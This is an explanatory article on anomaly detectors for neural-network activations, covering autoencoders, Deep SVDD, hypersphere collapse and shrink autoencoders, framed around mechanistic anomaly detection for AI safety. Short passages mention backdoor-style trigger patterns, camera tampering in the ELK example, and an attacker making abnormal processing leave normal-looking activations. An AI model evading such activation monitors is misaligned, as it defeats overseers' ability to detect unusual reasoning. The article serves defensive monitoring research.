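# Latent-space regularisation for detecting anomalous internal activations in neural networks

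## Normal data, latent spaces and anomaly scores

Anomaly detection is the task of finding observations that differ markedly from most of the data. Banks use it to catch fraudulent card payments, and factories use it to catch machines that are about to fail. Records of fraud or failure are usually scarce, and new cases may not resemble old ones, so most methods learn what ordinary examples look like and flag large departures from them. A method that trains only on ordinary examples is called a one-class method. Those examples are its normal data ("normal" here means ordinary, not Gaussian), and an anomaly is an example that differs from them in a way the detector should flag.

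The same technique works on data from inside a neural network. The observations are then the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer, and the aim is to flag answers it reached in an unusual way, even when the answers themselves look fine.

### Activations and autoencoders

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives from the previous layer, using weights fixed during training, and outputs a new list of numbers. These intermediate numbers are called activations and, unlike the weights, they change with each input. In a language model, researchers usually read activations from the residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads and adds to. The experiments in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) mostly used residual-stream activations, with some trials on the outputs of the feed-forward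 blocks inside each layer. To collect normal data, a researcher picks a layer, runs trusted prompts through the network (the monitored model), and stores the vector that each prompt produces at that layer.

One common way to model such vectors is an autoencoder, which consists of two networks that train together. The encoder φₑ turns an input x into a shorter vector z = φₑ(x), the latent vector. The decoder φ_d turns z back into an approximation of the original, x̂ = φ_d(z). The squared difference ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error. Training adjusts both networks to minimise

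(1/n) Σ ‖xᵢ − φ_d(φₑ(xᵢ))‖² + R

over n normal examples. This is the form that Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, give the objective. The term R is the regulariser and stands for whatever extra penalty or constraint the designer imposes. Some constraint is necessary, because an autoencoder free to copy its input would reach zero error and learn nothing about the data. The usual one is a bottleneck: z has far fewer entries than x. If 4,096 activations have to pass through 32 latent numbers, the autoencoder can rebuild a vector well only by exploiting regularities that are common in the normal data. An anomaly that lacks those regularities should come back distorted, so the reconstruction error can serve as its anomaly score.

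Autoencoders are expected to reconstruct anomalies poorly, but this is not guaranteed. In *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection*, Pang, Shen and colleagues (2020) point out that the training objective rewards good compression and does not include detection. They add that an autoencoder can memorise stray anomalies in its training data and then reconstruct anomalies with little error.

Another anomaly score needs only the encoder at test time. If training has packed the latent vectors of normal data into a small region, the distance of a new input's latent vector z from that region can measure how anomalous the input is.

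### Activation space and latent space

A detector of this kind uses two vector spaces. The first is the activation space of the monitored model, where each point is the full activation vector at the chosen layer. The model's training determined how these points are arranged. The second is the detector's latent space, where each point is a compressed vector z. In the example above, a prompt becomes a point in the 4,096-dimensional activation space, which the encoder maps to a point in the 32-dimensional latent space. Retraining the encoder changes the arrangement of points in the latent space but not in the activation space.

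Regularisation usually shapes the detector's latent space. Deep SVDD pulls latent vectors towards a fixed centre. The shrink autoencoder pulls them towards the origin by penalising their squared length. A variational autoencoder encodes each input as a Gaussian distribution and penalises its divergence from a standard Gaussian. None of these methods changes the monitored model's weights, so they can amplify or discard differences between its activation vectors but can't create them. If a suspicious prompt and a harmless prompt produce identical activations at the chosen layer, every encoder gives them the same latent representation.

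The literature uses the term "latent space" inconsistently. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses it for the monitored model's activations, so a Gaussian fitted directly to those activations counts as a latent-space method. Below, the term always means the detector's compressed space.

### From a score to a decision

A detector flags an input x if its score s(x) is at least a threshold τ. With no anomalies to learn from, the natural way to set τ is to choose a tolerable false-alarm rate and read the threshold off the scores of normal examples held back from training. For a rate of 1% and 1,000 such examples, τ is the tenth-highest score. It is easy to avoid false alarms with a ball large enough to enclose all the normal data, but hard to draw the boundary tightly enough that anomalies fall outside it.

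The tolerable false-alarm rate depends on who has to deal with the alarms. At a rate of 1%, a model that handles a million ordinary requests a day sets off about 10,000 false alarms. Ruff and colleagues describe a fraud department whose analysts can investigate only k alerts a day. For them, the useful measure is how many of the k highest-scoring cases are actually fraud.

To compare detectors without committing to one threshold, researchers often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal examples wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold τ. The area equals the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal example, with a tie counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose four normal examples score 1, 2, 3 and 5, and two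 anomalies score 4 and 6. The anomaly at 4 scores higher than three of the normal examples, and the anomaly at 6 scores higher than all four. The anomaly therefore has the higher score in seven of the eight pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.875.

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score anomalies as more normal than the normal data. Ruff and colleagues saw this when they trained nine detectors on clean images of handwritten digits and tested them on fifteen kinds of corruption. Their autoencoder scored 1.00 on digits with inverted stripes and 0.40 on digits that had changed size. A Gaussian fit scored 1.00 and 0.075 on the same two. An AUROC therefore measures a detector's performance on one particular set of anomalies, and may be a poor guide to its performance on another.

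AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare anomalies are. A detector that catches 99% of anomalies at a 1% false-alarm rate has an AUROC of at least 0.98, but if one input in 10,000 is anomalous, it raises about a hundred false alarms for every anomaly it catches.

### Mahalanobis distance and local outlier factor

Anomaly scores can also be computed without an autoencoder. Work on activations often uses two older measures, which can be applied to either raw activations or latent vectors.

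Mahalanobis distance is distance from the mean in units of the data's own spread. For a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together, it is

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

Suppose two activations each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both about 1.41 from the mean by Euclidean distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are about 1.03 and 4.47. Each coordinate of the second point is unremarkable, but the combination is unusual because the two activations nearly always rise and fall together. Checking one activation at a time would miss this.

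Ranking points by this distance is equivalent to fitting a single multivariate Gaussian and ranking them by how improbable they are under it. The method needs no neural network or training loop, so it is a natural baseline. Its weakness is the covariance matrix, which has about 8.4 million distinct entries for 4,096 activations. If there are fewer examples than dimensions, the matrix has no inverse and the formula fails. Compressing the vectors first is one way to avoid this.

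The local outlier factor (LOF) compares the density of data around a point with the density around each of its k nearest neighbours, without assuming a single centre. The "reachability distance" from a point A to a neighbour B is the larger of the ordinary distance between them and the distance from B to its own k-th nearest neighbour. The local density at A is one divided by the average reachability distance from A to its neighbours. LOF is the average local density at the neighbours divided by the local density at A.

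A value near 1 means that the point's surroundings are about as dense as its neighbours'. If a point lies 0.5 away from a cluster whose members have reachability distances of about 0.1, its LOF is about 5. The same gap beside a looser cluster, where 0.5 is the typical distance, gives a value near 1. LOF can therefore handle clusters of different densities. However, its values have no fixed meaning, so 1.1 may mark an outlier in one dataset while 2 is unremarkable in another.

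### Unusual inputs and unusual processing

All of these scores measure how far a vector lies from other vectors. Safety researchers want to detect something slightly different, which Paul Christiano described in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a post for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", and "latent" here is unrelated to latent space. In the post's running example, a model predicts that a diamond will still appear on camera, either because the diamond is safe or because someone has tampered with the camera.

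A mechanistic anomaly is an output produced by a different internal process from the one that operates on the examples defining normal behaviour. More generally, let f be a function that combines a model with some property of its output, let D be a training set, and let x\* be a new input. The question is how much of the gap between f(x\*) and the average value of f comes from the reasons f varies across D, and how much comes from new ones.

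Whether an input is unusual is a separate question from whether the network's internal activations are. A photograph of an aeroplane in garish paint is unusual, yet an image classifier may recognise it by the wings and tail as it does any other. Another photograph may look ordinary but contain a faint pattern that someone has trained the classifier to label "aeroplane". A detector of unusual inputs would flag the first photograph but might not flag the second. ARC also gives examples that involve no attacker. In one, a language model writes a story in which a character gets a factual question wrong. The model could produce the same text whether it lacks the answer or has the answer and represents the character as ignorant.

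Erik Jenner, in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* (2024), turned this into a task that experimenters can run. It has three parts:

- a function f, in practice the monitored model;
- a distribution of trusted inputs, on which f behaves normally by assumption;
- a distribution of untrusted inputs, which the detector must sort into normal and anomalous.

The detector's builder has f and a sample of trusted inputs, called the trusted set. Untrusted inputs may also be available during training, but without labels. With labels, the problem would be ordinary supervised classification. The experiments on "quirky" models have an offline setting, where the detector can also train on the unlabelled test inputs, and an online setting, where it can train only on trusted data. One-class methods fit the online setting.

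Jenner acknowledges that there is no generally accepted formal definition of an "anomalous mechanism", and that finding one may be the largest part of the problem. Detectors that read activations instead assume, as Keenan and colleagues put it in criticising them, that an anomalous mechanism leaves a detectable pattern in the activations. Unusual activations are an imperfect proxy for an anomalous mechanism, because a new topic can shift the activations while the model processes it as usual, and an attacker can make abnormal processing leave activations that look normal.

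### Two assumptions about normal data

Everything above assumes that someone can identify which examples are normal, which Ruff and colleagues consider rare in practice. Training sets described as normal usually contain some fraction η of undetected anomalies, and the larger η is, the more the learned boundary shifts to include them. With activations, even careful labelling can leave anomalies in the trusted set. A checker with the right answers can confirm that an output is correct, but not that the model arrived at it in the normal way, which is what the trusted set requires.

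All anomaly detection relies on normal data filling only a small part of the space, but that part could consist of several separate pieces. Pang and colleagues note that one-class methods also assume all normal examples belong to one class that a compact model can summarise, and warn that these methods may work badly when the normal class is complex. Suppose, in one dimension, that half the normal data lies close to −5 and the other half close to +5. The mean is 0, so an anomaly at 0 has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, even though no normal example lies near it. Every normal example has a distance of about 1, and so gets a higher anomaly score than the anomaly itself.

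Prompts to a language model include computer code, French, legal questions and poetry, and the activations they produce may not form a single group. If a detector gives too many false alarms on poetry, its builder will want to add poems to the trusted set. Someone then has to certify more examples, and the normal data becomes less compact.

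## Deep SVDD: fitting a small sphere around normal data

Deep Support Vector Data Description, or Deep SVDD, trains a neural network to map normal data close to one fixed point in latent space. An input's distance from that point is its anomaly score. Unlike an autoencoder, the finished detector has no decoder. The idea of enclosing normal data in a small sphere comes from two older methods that use kernels instead of neural networks.

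### The kernel methods behind it

A kernel k(x, y) measures how similar two inputs are. Each kernel corresponds to a map Φ into a feature space, often with very many dimensions, where k(x, y) is the dot product of Φ(x) and Φ(y). An algorithm that needs only dot products can therefore work in that space without computing Φ.

The one-class support vector machine, which Schölkopf et al. (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, described, looks for a hyperplane that separates the mapped data from the origin by the widest possible margin. For n training examples, it solves

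minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ

subject to ⟨w, Φ(xᵢ)⟩ ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

The vector w is perpendicular to the hyperplane, which lies at a distance ρ/‖w‖ from the origin. The slack variable ξᵢ is the amount by which example i falls short of the boundary. The method classifies a new input x as an anomaly if ⟨w, Φ(x)⟩ < ρ. In effect, it uses the origin in place of anomalous training examples.

Support vector data description (SVDD), which Tax and Duin published in 2004, uses a sphere. It looks for the centre c and radius R that solve

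minimise R² + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ

subject to ‖Φ(xᵢ) − c‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0,

and flags any input that lands outside. With the widely used Gaussian kernel the two methods are equivalent. That kernel gives k(x, x) = 1 for every x, so all mapped points lie on a sphere of radius 1 around the origin, and a hyperplane and a ball both cut a cap out of it.

The parameter ν, between 0 and 1, controls how many training examples can fall outside the sphere. If n_out examples are outside, shrinking R² by a small amount δ lowers the first term by δ and raises the penalty by δ·n_out/(νn), so shrinking lowers the objective as long as n_out is below νn. At the optimal radius, ν is an upper bound on the share of examples outside the sphere and a lower bound on the share outside or on its surface. With 1,000 examples and ν = 0.05, at most 50 are outside and at least 50 are outside or on the surface.

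If the training data is clean, ν is roughly the false-alarm rate, as Ruff and colleagues point out in their 2020 review. If the data contains hidden anomalies, ν can represent a guess at their share, but the method can't distinguish between the two cases.

Kernel methods compare every pair of training examples, so the computation they need grows at least with the square of the number of examples. They also have to keep some of the training data to score new inputs, and they usually need hand-designed features for complex data such as images.

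### The network, the centre and the two losses

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, replaced the kernel's map Φ with a neural network φ that learns its own features. They first train an ordinary autoencoder on the normal data, keep its encoder as the starting point for φ, and discard the decoder. They then run training data through φ once and take the mean of the latent vectors as the centre c, which stays fixed from then on. Finally, gradient descent adjusts the weights W of the network to reduce the one-class loss

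(1/n) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σ ‖Wˡ‖².

The first term is the mean squared distance from the centre. The second is weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, summed over the layers l.

A second version, the soft-boundary loss, keeps the radius and the parameter ν from SVDD:

R² + (1/νn) Σ max{0, ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² − R²} + (λ/2) Σ ‖Wˡ‖².

Here only examples outside the sphere add to the penalty, whereas the one-class loss counts every example, however close it already is to c. The weights and the radius R change on different scales, so training alternates between them. In the paper's experiments, training updates the weights for five passes through the data with R fixed, then sets R to its best value for the current latent vectors.

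The anomaly score for either version is s(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖². For the soft-boundary version, one can subtract R² so that inputs outside the sphere score above zero. Scoring an input requires one pass through the network and no stored training data.

To bring all the normal examples close to c, the network has to ignore their differences and respond to what they share. An anomaly that lacks the shared features should then land somewhere else, but the loss contains no anomalies, so nothing enforces this. An anomaly that differs from normal data only in ways the network has learned to ignore will also land near c.

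### Collapse

The easiest way to bring all normal data to the centre is to map every input to it. If φ(x) = c for every x, the distance term and all anomaly scores are zero. Since ties count as half, the AUROC is 0.5. This failure is known as hypersphere collapse, and it can't be detected from the training loss because a collapsed network has the lowest possible loss.

A network with one layer and one input can collapse to a constant output. Let φ(x) = wx + b, let the normal examples be x = 1 and x = 2, and fix the centre at c = 1. Setting w = 0 and b = 1 gives an output of 1 for every input and a loss of zero. Weight decay doesn't prevent this, because its penalty on w is also smallest at w = 0.

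Without the bias b, the network is φ(x) = wx, and no value of w sends both 1 and 2 to the centre. Ignoring weight decay, the best choice is w = 0.6, which gives outputs of 0.6 and 1.2 and a mean squared distance of 0.1. An input of 10 now maps to 6 and scores 25, so the detector works. But if training can also choose the centre, the network collapses again, because w = 0 and c = 0 give zero loss. Fixing the centre at 0 by hand also causes collapse.

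Deep networks can produce a constant output in the same ways. A bias in any hidden layer is enough, since zero weights in that layer make its output constant. Bounded activation functions can also supply a bias. If some feature is positive for every input, a large weight on it pushes a sigmoid unit to almost exactly 1, and the next layer can use that 1 as a bias. Ruff and colleagues therefore recommend fixing c away from the output that all-zero weights would produce, leaving out all bias terms, and using unbounded activation functions such as ReLU.

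These rules prevent the forms of collapse that the paper identifies, but they don't guarantee that there are no others. For example, a coordinate that equals 1 in every normal example can act as a bias term. The network can use that coordinate alone to map all the normal data exactly to c, and it will then give a score of zero to any anomaly that leaves the coordinate unchanged.

### What the remedies cost

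In *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification*, Chong, Ruff and colleagues (2020) argued that a network may learn worse features without biases, which shift a unit's activation. They put the biases back and tried two regularisers to prevent collapse instead. One makes the network predict random labels from its latent vectors, with new labels at every step. The other adds a penalty when the latent vectors in a training batch vary too little.

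At learning rates of 0.01 and 0.1, both regularised versions collapsed, and so did the standard version without biases. At a low learning rate, the biases hardly mattered. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the mean AUROC was 0.679 without biases and 0.677 with biases but no regulariser. So collapse depends on training as well as on the architecture. These experiments also kept the epoch that scored best on validation data containing anomalies, which isn't possible when only normal data is available.

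Researchers disagree about the fixed centre. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection*, argue that averaging a network's initial outputs gives an imprecise centre and makes detection significantly less accurate. Ruff and colleagues had tried other centres and got similar results, though training was faster and more reliable with a centre near the initial outputs. Yang and colleagues propose learning the centre and radius together with the weights, while requiring a few labelled anomalies to stay outside a larger sphere. A constant map would violate that requirement, but the method is no longer one-class because it needs labelled anomalies.

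A remedy that needs only normal data comes from Abu Zaid, Katzke and colleagues (2025), in *On Uniformly Scaling Flows*. They use invertible networks that stretch or shrink volume by the same factor |det J| everywhere. Fitting such a network by maximum likelihood, with a Gaussian around c as the target distribution, turns out to minimise

(1/n) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² − ln |det J|.

This is the one-class loss with a different second term. In the one-layer example, |det J| is |w|, so the loss goes to infinity as w goes to zero, which makes the bias harmless. For the examples 1 and 2, the best weight is √2. The drawback is that an invertible network can't compress, because its latent vectors have as many entries as its inputs.

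### Handwritten digits, photographs and stop signs

Ruff and colleagues tested Deep SVDD on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. They ran one experiment for each of the ten classes in each dataset, training only on images of that class, about 6,000 for MNIST and 5,000 for CIFAR-10. They then tested on 10,000 images, in which images from the other nine classes were the anomalies. The latent vectors had 32 entries for MNIST and 128 for CIFAR-10. In a further experiment, they trained on 780 photographs of stop signs and tested on 270 ordinary ones and 20 adversarial ones, which an attack algorithm had altered to fool a classifier.

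The table gives mean AUROCs, over the ten classes in the first two columns.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Stop signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD, one-class loss | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Deep SVDD, soft boundary | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Kernel SVDD / one-class SVM | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Kernel density estimation | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Isolation forest | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Autoencoder | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
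| AnoGAN (generative network) | 0.91 | 0.62 | did not converge |

Deep SVDD performed best on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, it beat the other two deep methods on average but only matched the kernel methods. Kernel SVDD had a slight advantage there because its kernel width was chosen by performance on a small sample of labelled test images, but kernel density estimation did just as well without this advantage.

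The scores behind these averages also differ widely between classes. With birds as the normal data, Deep SVDD scored 0.51, which is close to guessing. Kernel density estimation did better than Deep SVDD on deer, frogs and trucks, classes whose images share an overall layout or colour. Most truck pictures, for instance, have street below and sky above. Deep SVDD did better on cats, dogs and horses.

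The stop-sign result is the closest of the three to a security problem, but it is weak evidence. Deep SVDD beat the autoencoder by about 0.01, with standard deviations near 0.03 and only 20 adversarial images. The highest-scoring signs included some adversarial ones, but also ordinary signs that were badly cropped or photographed at odd angles, so an analyst would have had to separate these from the attacks.

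### Image benchmarks since then

Other methods soon scored higher on one-class CIFAR-10. Chong and colleagues measured 0.87 for a method that learns to recognise geometric transformations of the normal images, against 0.68 for Deep SVDD. Even a one-class SVM on the features of a pretrained image classifier scored 0.75, although Deep SVDD had started from that same classifier and fine-tuned it.

But these results depended on the kind of anomaly. When the researchers treated all ten classes as normal and made anomalies by drawing random strokes on the pictures, Deep SVDD scored 0.86, the transformation method 0.74 and the SVM 0.67. They suspect that treating one class as normal and the rest as anomalies makes the task too easy for methods that exploit the shapes of objects.

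Much of the work on images in 2025 used more realistic tests, such as MVTec AD and VisA, which contain photographs of industrial products with and without defects. Scores on MVTec AD are close to the maximum. *ADPretrain* (2025) reports image-level AUROCs of up to 0.991, using features from a large pretrained encoder adapted for anomaly detection. *Search is All You Need for Few-shot Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports 0.976 on MVTec AD and 0.927 on VisA, using a few normal images.

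*Foundation Visual Encoders Are Secretly Few-Shot Anomaly Detectors* (2025) reports a score of 0.961 using a single normal image per product category. With other pretrained encoders, the same detector scores as low as 0.731, so the choice of features matters a great deal. Deep SVDD's 2018 networks had to learn their features from a few thousand images of one class, and the current scores show that this was a large handicap. A detector on a language model's activations avoids this handicap because the language model has already learned features from far more data.

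### Adding a decoder back

The review by Ruff and colleagues lists several other defences against collapse, including frozen features, artificial anomalies and a reconstruction term. Adding a reconstruction term means keeping the decoder that Deep SVDD discards.

If the encoder in the earlier one-layer example with a bias collapses, the inputs 1 and 2 both get the latent value 1. The decoder then has to return the same reconstruction for both. The error is lowest when that reconstruction is 1.5, which leaves a squared error of 0.25 on each input. In general, the lowest mean squared reconstruction error with a collapsed encoder equals the variance of the data. Giving the two inputs different latent values allows the decoder to avoid this error, so the constant map is no longer the best solution.

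Latent values for different inputs can still be very close, however, such as 0.999 and 1.001, if the decoder magnifies the difference. Reconstruction therefore prevents complete collapse but doesn't fix the scale of the latent space. Shrinking all distances by the same factor doesn't change the ranking of inputs, so the AUROC stays the same. A more serious problem is that the latent vector now has to retain differences between normal examples that Deep SVDD training would encourage the network to discard.

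Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Anomaly Detection by One Class Latent Regularized Networks*, built a more elaborate version with two autoencoders. The first reconstructs the image, and a discriminator tries to tell its reconstructions from real images. The second autoencoder learns to reconstruct real images well and the first one's output badly. The total loss has five terms:

- the reconstruction error of the first autoencoder (weight 1);
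- the adversarial loss from the contest with the discriminator (weight 5);
- the distance between the latent vector of an image and the one that the second encoder computes from its reconstruction (weight 1), which keeps latent vectors from drifting;
- the mean squared distance of latent vectors from a centre c, as in Deep SVDD (weight 0.05);
- the dual loss, which is the second autoencoder's error on real images minus 0.4 times its error on reconstructed ones (weight 1).

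At test time, an image passes through both autoencoders in turn, and the anomaly score is the difference between the original image and the final output. Distance from the centre is used in training but not directly in the score.

On the stop signs, this system scored 0.969, against 0.803 for Deep SVDD. Very little of the gain came from the latent regulariser. Chen and colleagues added their loss terms one at a time on five of the tasks. The centre term raised the AUROC by 0.02 on four tasks and by 0.05 on the stop signs, and the dual loss then raised it by 0.29 to 0.41. With birds as the normal data, the score rose from 0.61 to 0.63 with the centre term and then to 0.98 with the dual loss. The comparison doesn't report the spread over repeated runs, so the gains of 0.02 could be noise. It also doesn't show how well latent distance would have worked as the score.

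A decoder does allow a simpler choice of centre, the origin. Deep SVDD can't use the origin, because all-zero weights would map every input there and give zero loss. With a reconstruction term, those weights give a large loss, so the shrink autoencoder safely pulls its latent vectors straight towards the origin.

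## The shrink autoencoder on network traffic

*Learning Neural Representations for Network Anomaly Detection* (Cao, Nicolau and McDermott, 2019) introduces the shrink autoencoder to detect attacks on computer networks, where ordinary traffic is plentiful but labelled attacks are scarce. The labelled attacks also go out of date as attackers change their methods.

The shortage of labelled attacks makes a detector hard to tune as well as to train. A one-class SVM needs a kernel width and a value of ν, and the local outlier factor needs a number of neighbours k. Without labelled attacks to test different settings on, the operator has to guess, and settings that worked on last year's attacks may fail on new ones. Cao and colleagues wanted a representation of traffic in which these choices would hardly matter.

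Network records are also awkward for any method that relies on distances. In NSL-KDD, a modified version of a 1999 competition dataset, each record describes one connection with 41 features. Three of these are categories, such as the protocol or the type of service. To make a category numeric, researchers give each value its own coordinate, which is 1 for records with that value and 0 for all others. This turns the 41 features into 122 coordinates, most of which are zero in any one record. Two harmless connections can then be far apart only because they use different services.

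### The loss, and why the origin

The shrink autoencoder adds one term to the ordinary reconstruction loss. For n normal examples, training minimises

(1/n) Σ ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖² + λ (1/n) Σ ‖zᵢ‖².

The second term, the shrink regulariser, pulls the latent vectors of normal data towards the origin. The first term keeps them from all collapsing to that point, because the decoder can't reconstruct different inputs from identical latent vectors. As in Deep SVDD, nothing in the loss forces the encoder to map anomalies away from the origin.

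The choice of the origin has to do with the tanh units in the bottleneck. A tanh unit maps its input to a value between −1 and 1, and its curve is steep around zero and almost flat at both ends. Inputs of 0 and 1 give outputs of 0 and 0.76, but inputs of 3 and 4 give 0.995 and 0.999. If normal data sat at a flat end, an anomaly's input to the unit could be very different from normal while its output was almost the same. Around zero, the same difference in input produces a clear difference in output, and the output can move in either direction.

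Tuning λ on known attacks would bring back the problem the method is meant to solve. Cao and colleagues chose λ = 10 without using anomalies, and later work copied the value. At that setting, a latent vector with a squared length of 0.01 adds as much to the loss as a squared reconstruction error of 0.1. The balance depends on the dataset because the reconstruction error is a sum over all input coordinates. The same λ therefore has a relatively stronger effect on records with nine features than on records with hundreds.

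### A variational autoencoder with a very narrow prior

The same paper applies the idea to a variational autoencoder, whose encoder gives each latent coordinate a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The decoder takes a random draw from that Gaussian. The regulariser usually pulls the Gaussian towards a standard Gaussian, called the prior. This encourages normal data to spread over a region of roughly unit width, but a detector based on a small region needs the data to be concentrated.

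Cao and colleagues gave the prior a width of almost zero instead. In the limit, such a prior puts all its probability on a single point, which mathematicians call a Dirac delta, and the model is therefore known as the Dirac delta variational autoencoder. For a prior of width ε, the divergence for one coordinate is

ln(ε/σ) + (σ² + μ²)/(2ε²) − ½.

If the encoder sets σ = ε, the KL term reduces to μ²/(2ε²), which is the shrink penalty with a very large weight. For a mean of 0.1, the penalty is 0.005 under the ordinary prior and 50 under a prior of width 0.01. An exact Dirac delta would make the penalty infinite, so ε must stay above zero.

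Multiplying μ, σ and ε by the same factor leaves the divergence unchanged. If we scale an ordinary variational autoencoder's whole latent space down by a factor of 100 and have the decoder scale it back up, the loss under a prior of width 0.01 is exactly the same as before. In principle, the narrow prior therefore needn't rearrange the latent space. In practice, the decoder starts training with small weights and would have to make some of them about 100 times larger to undo the scaling, so the two models may well learn different arrangements.

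### Fourteen datasets and a centroid

Cao and colleagues tested the autoencoder on fourteen datasets, some from networks and some from elsewhere, training it only on normal data each time. They then ran simple one-class classifiers, including a one-class SVM and the local outlier factor, on the latent vectors and compared the results with those on the original features.

The simplest classifier was the centroid score. It standardises each coordinate with the mean and standard deviation of the normal training data and measures the distance from the centre. This is Mahalanobis distance without the correlations between coordinates, and it has no settings to tune. Standardising cancels the overall scale of the latent space, so halving every latent vector, in training and at test time, changes no score. The shrink regulariser can therefore help the centroid score only by changing how inputs are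 arranged relative to each other.

The encoding improved the centroid score on NSL-KDD, UNSW-NB15 (a 2015 traffic dataset with nine types of attack) and InternetAds (a set of web images in which the task is to spot advertisements). It did worse than the original features on Shuttle and Arrhythmia. Shuttle has only nine features, which leaves little for an encoder to remove. Arrhythmia has more than 200 features but covers only a few hundred patients, which may be too few to train a useful encoder.

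On the latent vectors, the classifiers performed about equally well over a wide range of settings. This result is the most relevant to the original problem, because an operator with no attacks to tune on could choose a setting more or less arbitrarily and lose little performance.

### Latent distance against reconstruction error

The shrink autoencoder keeps its decoder, so it can score anomalies by reconstruction error as well as by distance in the latent space. In the experiments by Cao and colleagues, latent distance often beat reconstruction error. In *A Double-Shrink Autoencoder for Network Anomaly Detection*, Bui, Van and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison on six network datasets, four of them from CTU-13, a collection of botnet traffic recordings. They included a denoising autoencoder, which learns to rebuild clean inputs from corrupted copies and has no shrink regulariser.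 The table gives mean AUROCs over ten runs, and "Latent" means the centroid score on latent vectors.

| Dataset | Denoising, latent | Denoising, reconstruction | Shrink, latent | Shrink, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 0.854 | 0.930 | 0.960 | 0.920 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.690 | 0.873 | 0.896 | 0.810 |
| CTU-13, scenario 8 | 0.938 | 0.960 | 0.982 | 0.951 |
| CTU-13, scenario 9 | 0.655 | 0.903 | 0.940 | 0.703 |
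| CTU-13, scenario 10 | 0.951 | 0.958 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| CTU-13, scenario 13 | 0.711 | 0.952 | 0.964 | 0.887 |

Reconstruction error is the better score on all six datasets without the regulariser, but latent distance is better on five and equal on the sixth when the regulariser is added. The regulariser therefore works as intended, at least for a score that measures distance from a single centre.

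The size of the benefit depends on the baseline. The shrink model's latent distance scores 0.285 higher than the denoising model's on scenario 9 and 0.206 higher on UNSW-NB15. But the denoising model's reconstruction error works much better than its latent distance, so it is the more realistic baseline. Compared with that, the shrink model's latent distance gains between 0.012 and 0.039. One drawback of the shrink model is a worse reconstruction score, which fell on five of the six datasets and by 0.2 on scenario 9.

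### Latent distance with little or no pull

Later evidence on NSL-KDD complicates the case for regularisation. Baptiste, Saddem and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in NSL-KDD Using β-VAE*, trained variational autoencoders with eight latent coordinates and a standard Gaussian prior, and varied β, the weight on the divergence from that prior. Their latent score was the average distance from a record's latent vector to its k nearest neighbours among the latent vectors of the normal training data. The table shows some of their mean AUROCs over four runs.

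| β | Latent distance, k = 1 | Latent distance, k = 5,000 | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.941 | 0.977 | 0.968 |
| 0.00001 | 0.945 | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| 0.01 | 0.935 | 0.968 | 0.964 |
| 0.1 | 0.911 | 0.953 | 0.965 |
| 0.5 | 0.751 | 0.917 | 0.963 |

Latent distance already reaches 0.977 with no pull towards the prior. The best value of β adds 0.002, and a strong pull lowers the score markedly. Reconstruction error hardly changes with β. Unlike the shrink regulariser, the divergence penalty pushes the encoder to give every record the same broad Gaussian. When it succeeds, random draws for different records overlap, so the distances between them carry less information.

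The other difference is the score. The centroid score assumes that normal data forms one cluster around one centre, but nothing in the training of an unregularised autoencoder encourages that arrangement. A nearest-neighbour score only requires normal test records to land near normal training records. Much of the shrink regulariser's benefit in the experiments by Bui and colleagues seems likely to come from making the latent space suit a very simple score.

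A simple score has advantages, though, because the nearest-neighbour method has to store the training vectors and its performance depends on k. At β = 0.00001, raising k from 1 to 5,000 lifts the AUROC from 0.945 to 0.979, and with k = 1 the method does worse than reconstruction error. Baptiste and colleagues could see that 5,000 was best because they had labelled attacks to test on, but an operator without any would have to guess.

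### The double-shrink autoencoder

The attacks in NSL-KDD fall into four groups. Denial-of-service attacks flood a machine with traffic, and probes scan it for weaknesses, so both leave obvious patterns across many connections. In a user-to-root attack, someone with an ordinary account takes over the machine. In a remote-to-local attack, an outsider gains access to the machine, for example by guessing a password. The harmful part of a remote-to-local attack is inside the data packets, and the connection otherwise looks mostly normal.

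The shrink autoencoder had more trouble with remote-to-local attacks than with the other groups, and Bui and colleagues designed the double-shrink autoencoder for them. It sends each record through the same autoencoder twice:

1. The encoder maps the record x to a latent vector z₁, and the decoder turns z₁ into a first reconstruction x̂₁.
2. The encoder maps x̂₁ to a second latent vector z₂, and the decoder turns z₂ into a second reconstruction x̂₂.

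Training on normal data minimises the average of

‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x̂₁ − x̂₂‖² + α(‖z₁‖² + ‖z₂‖²),

plus weight decay. The weight α plays the part of λ and keeps its value of 10. At test time, the anomaly score is the centroid score of z₂.

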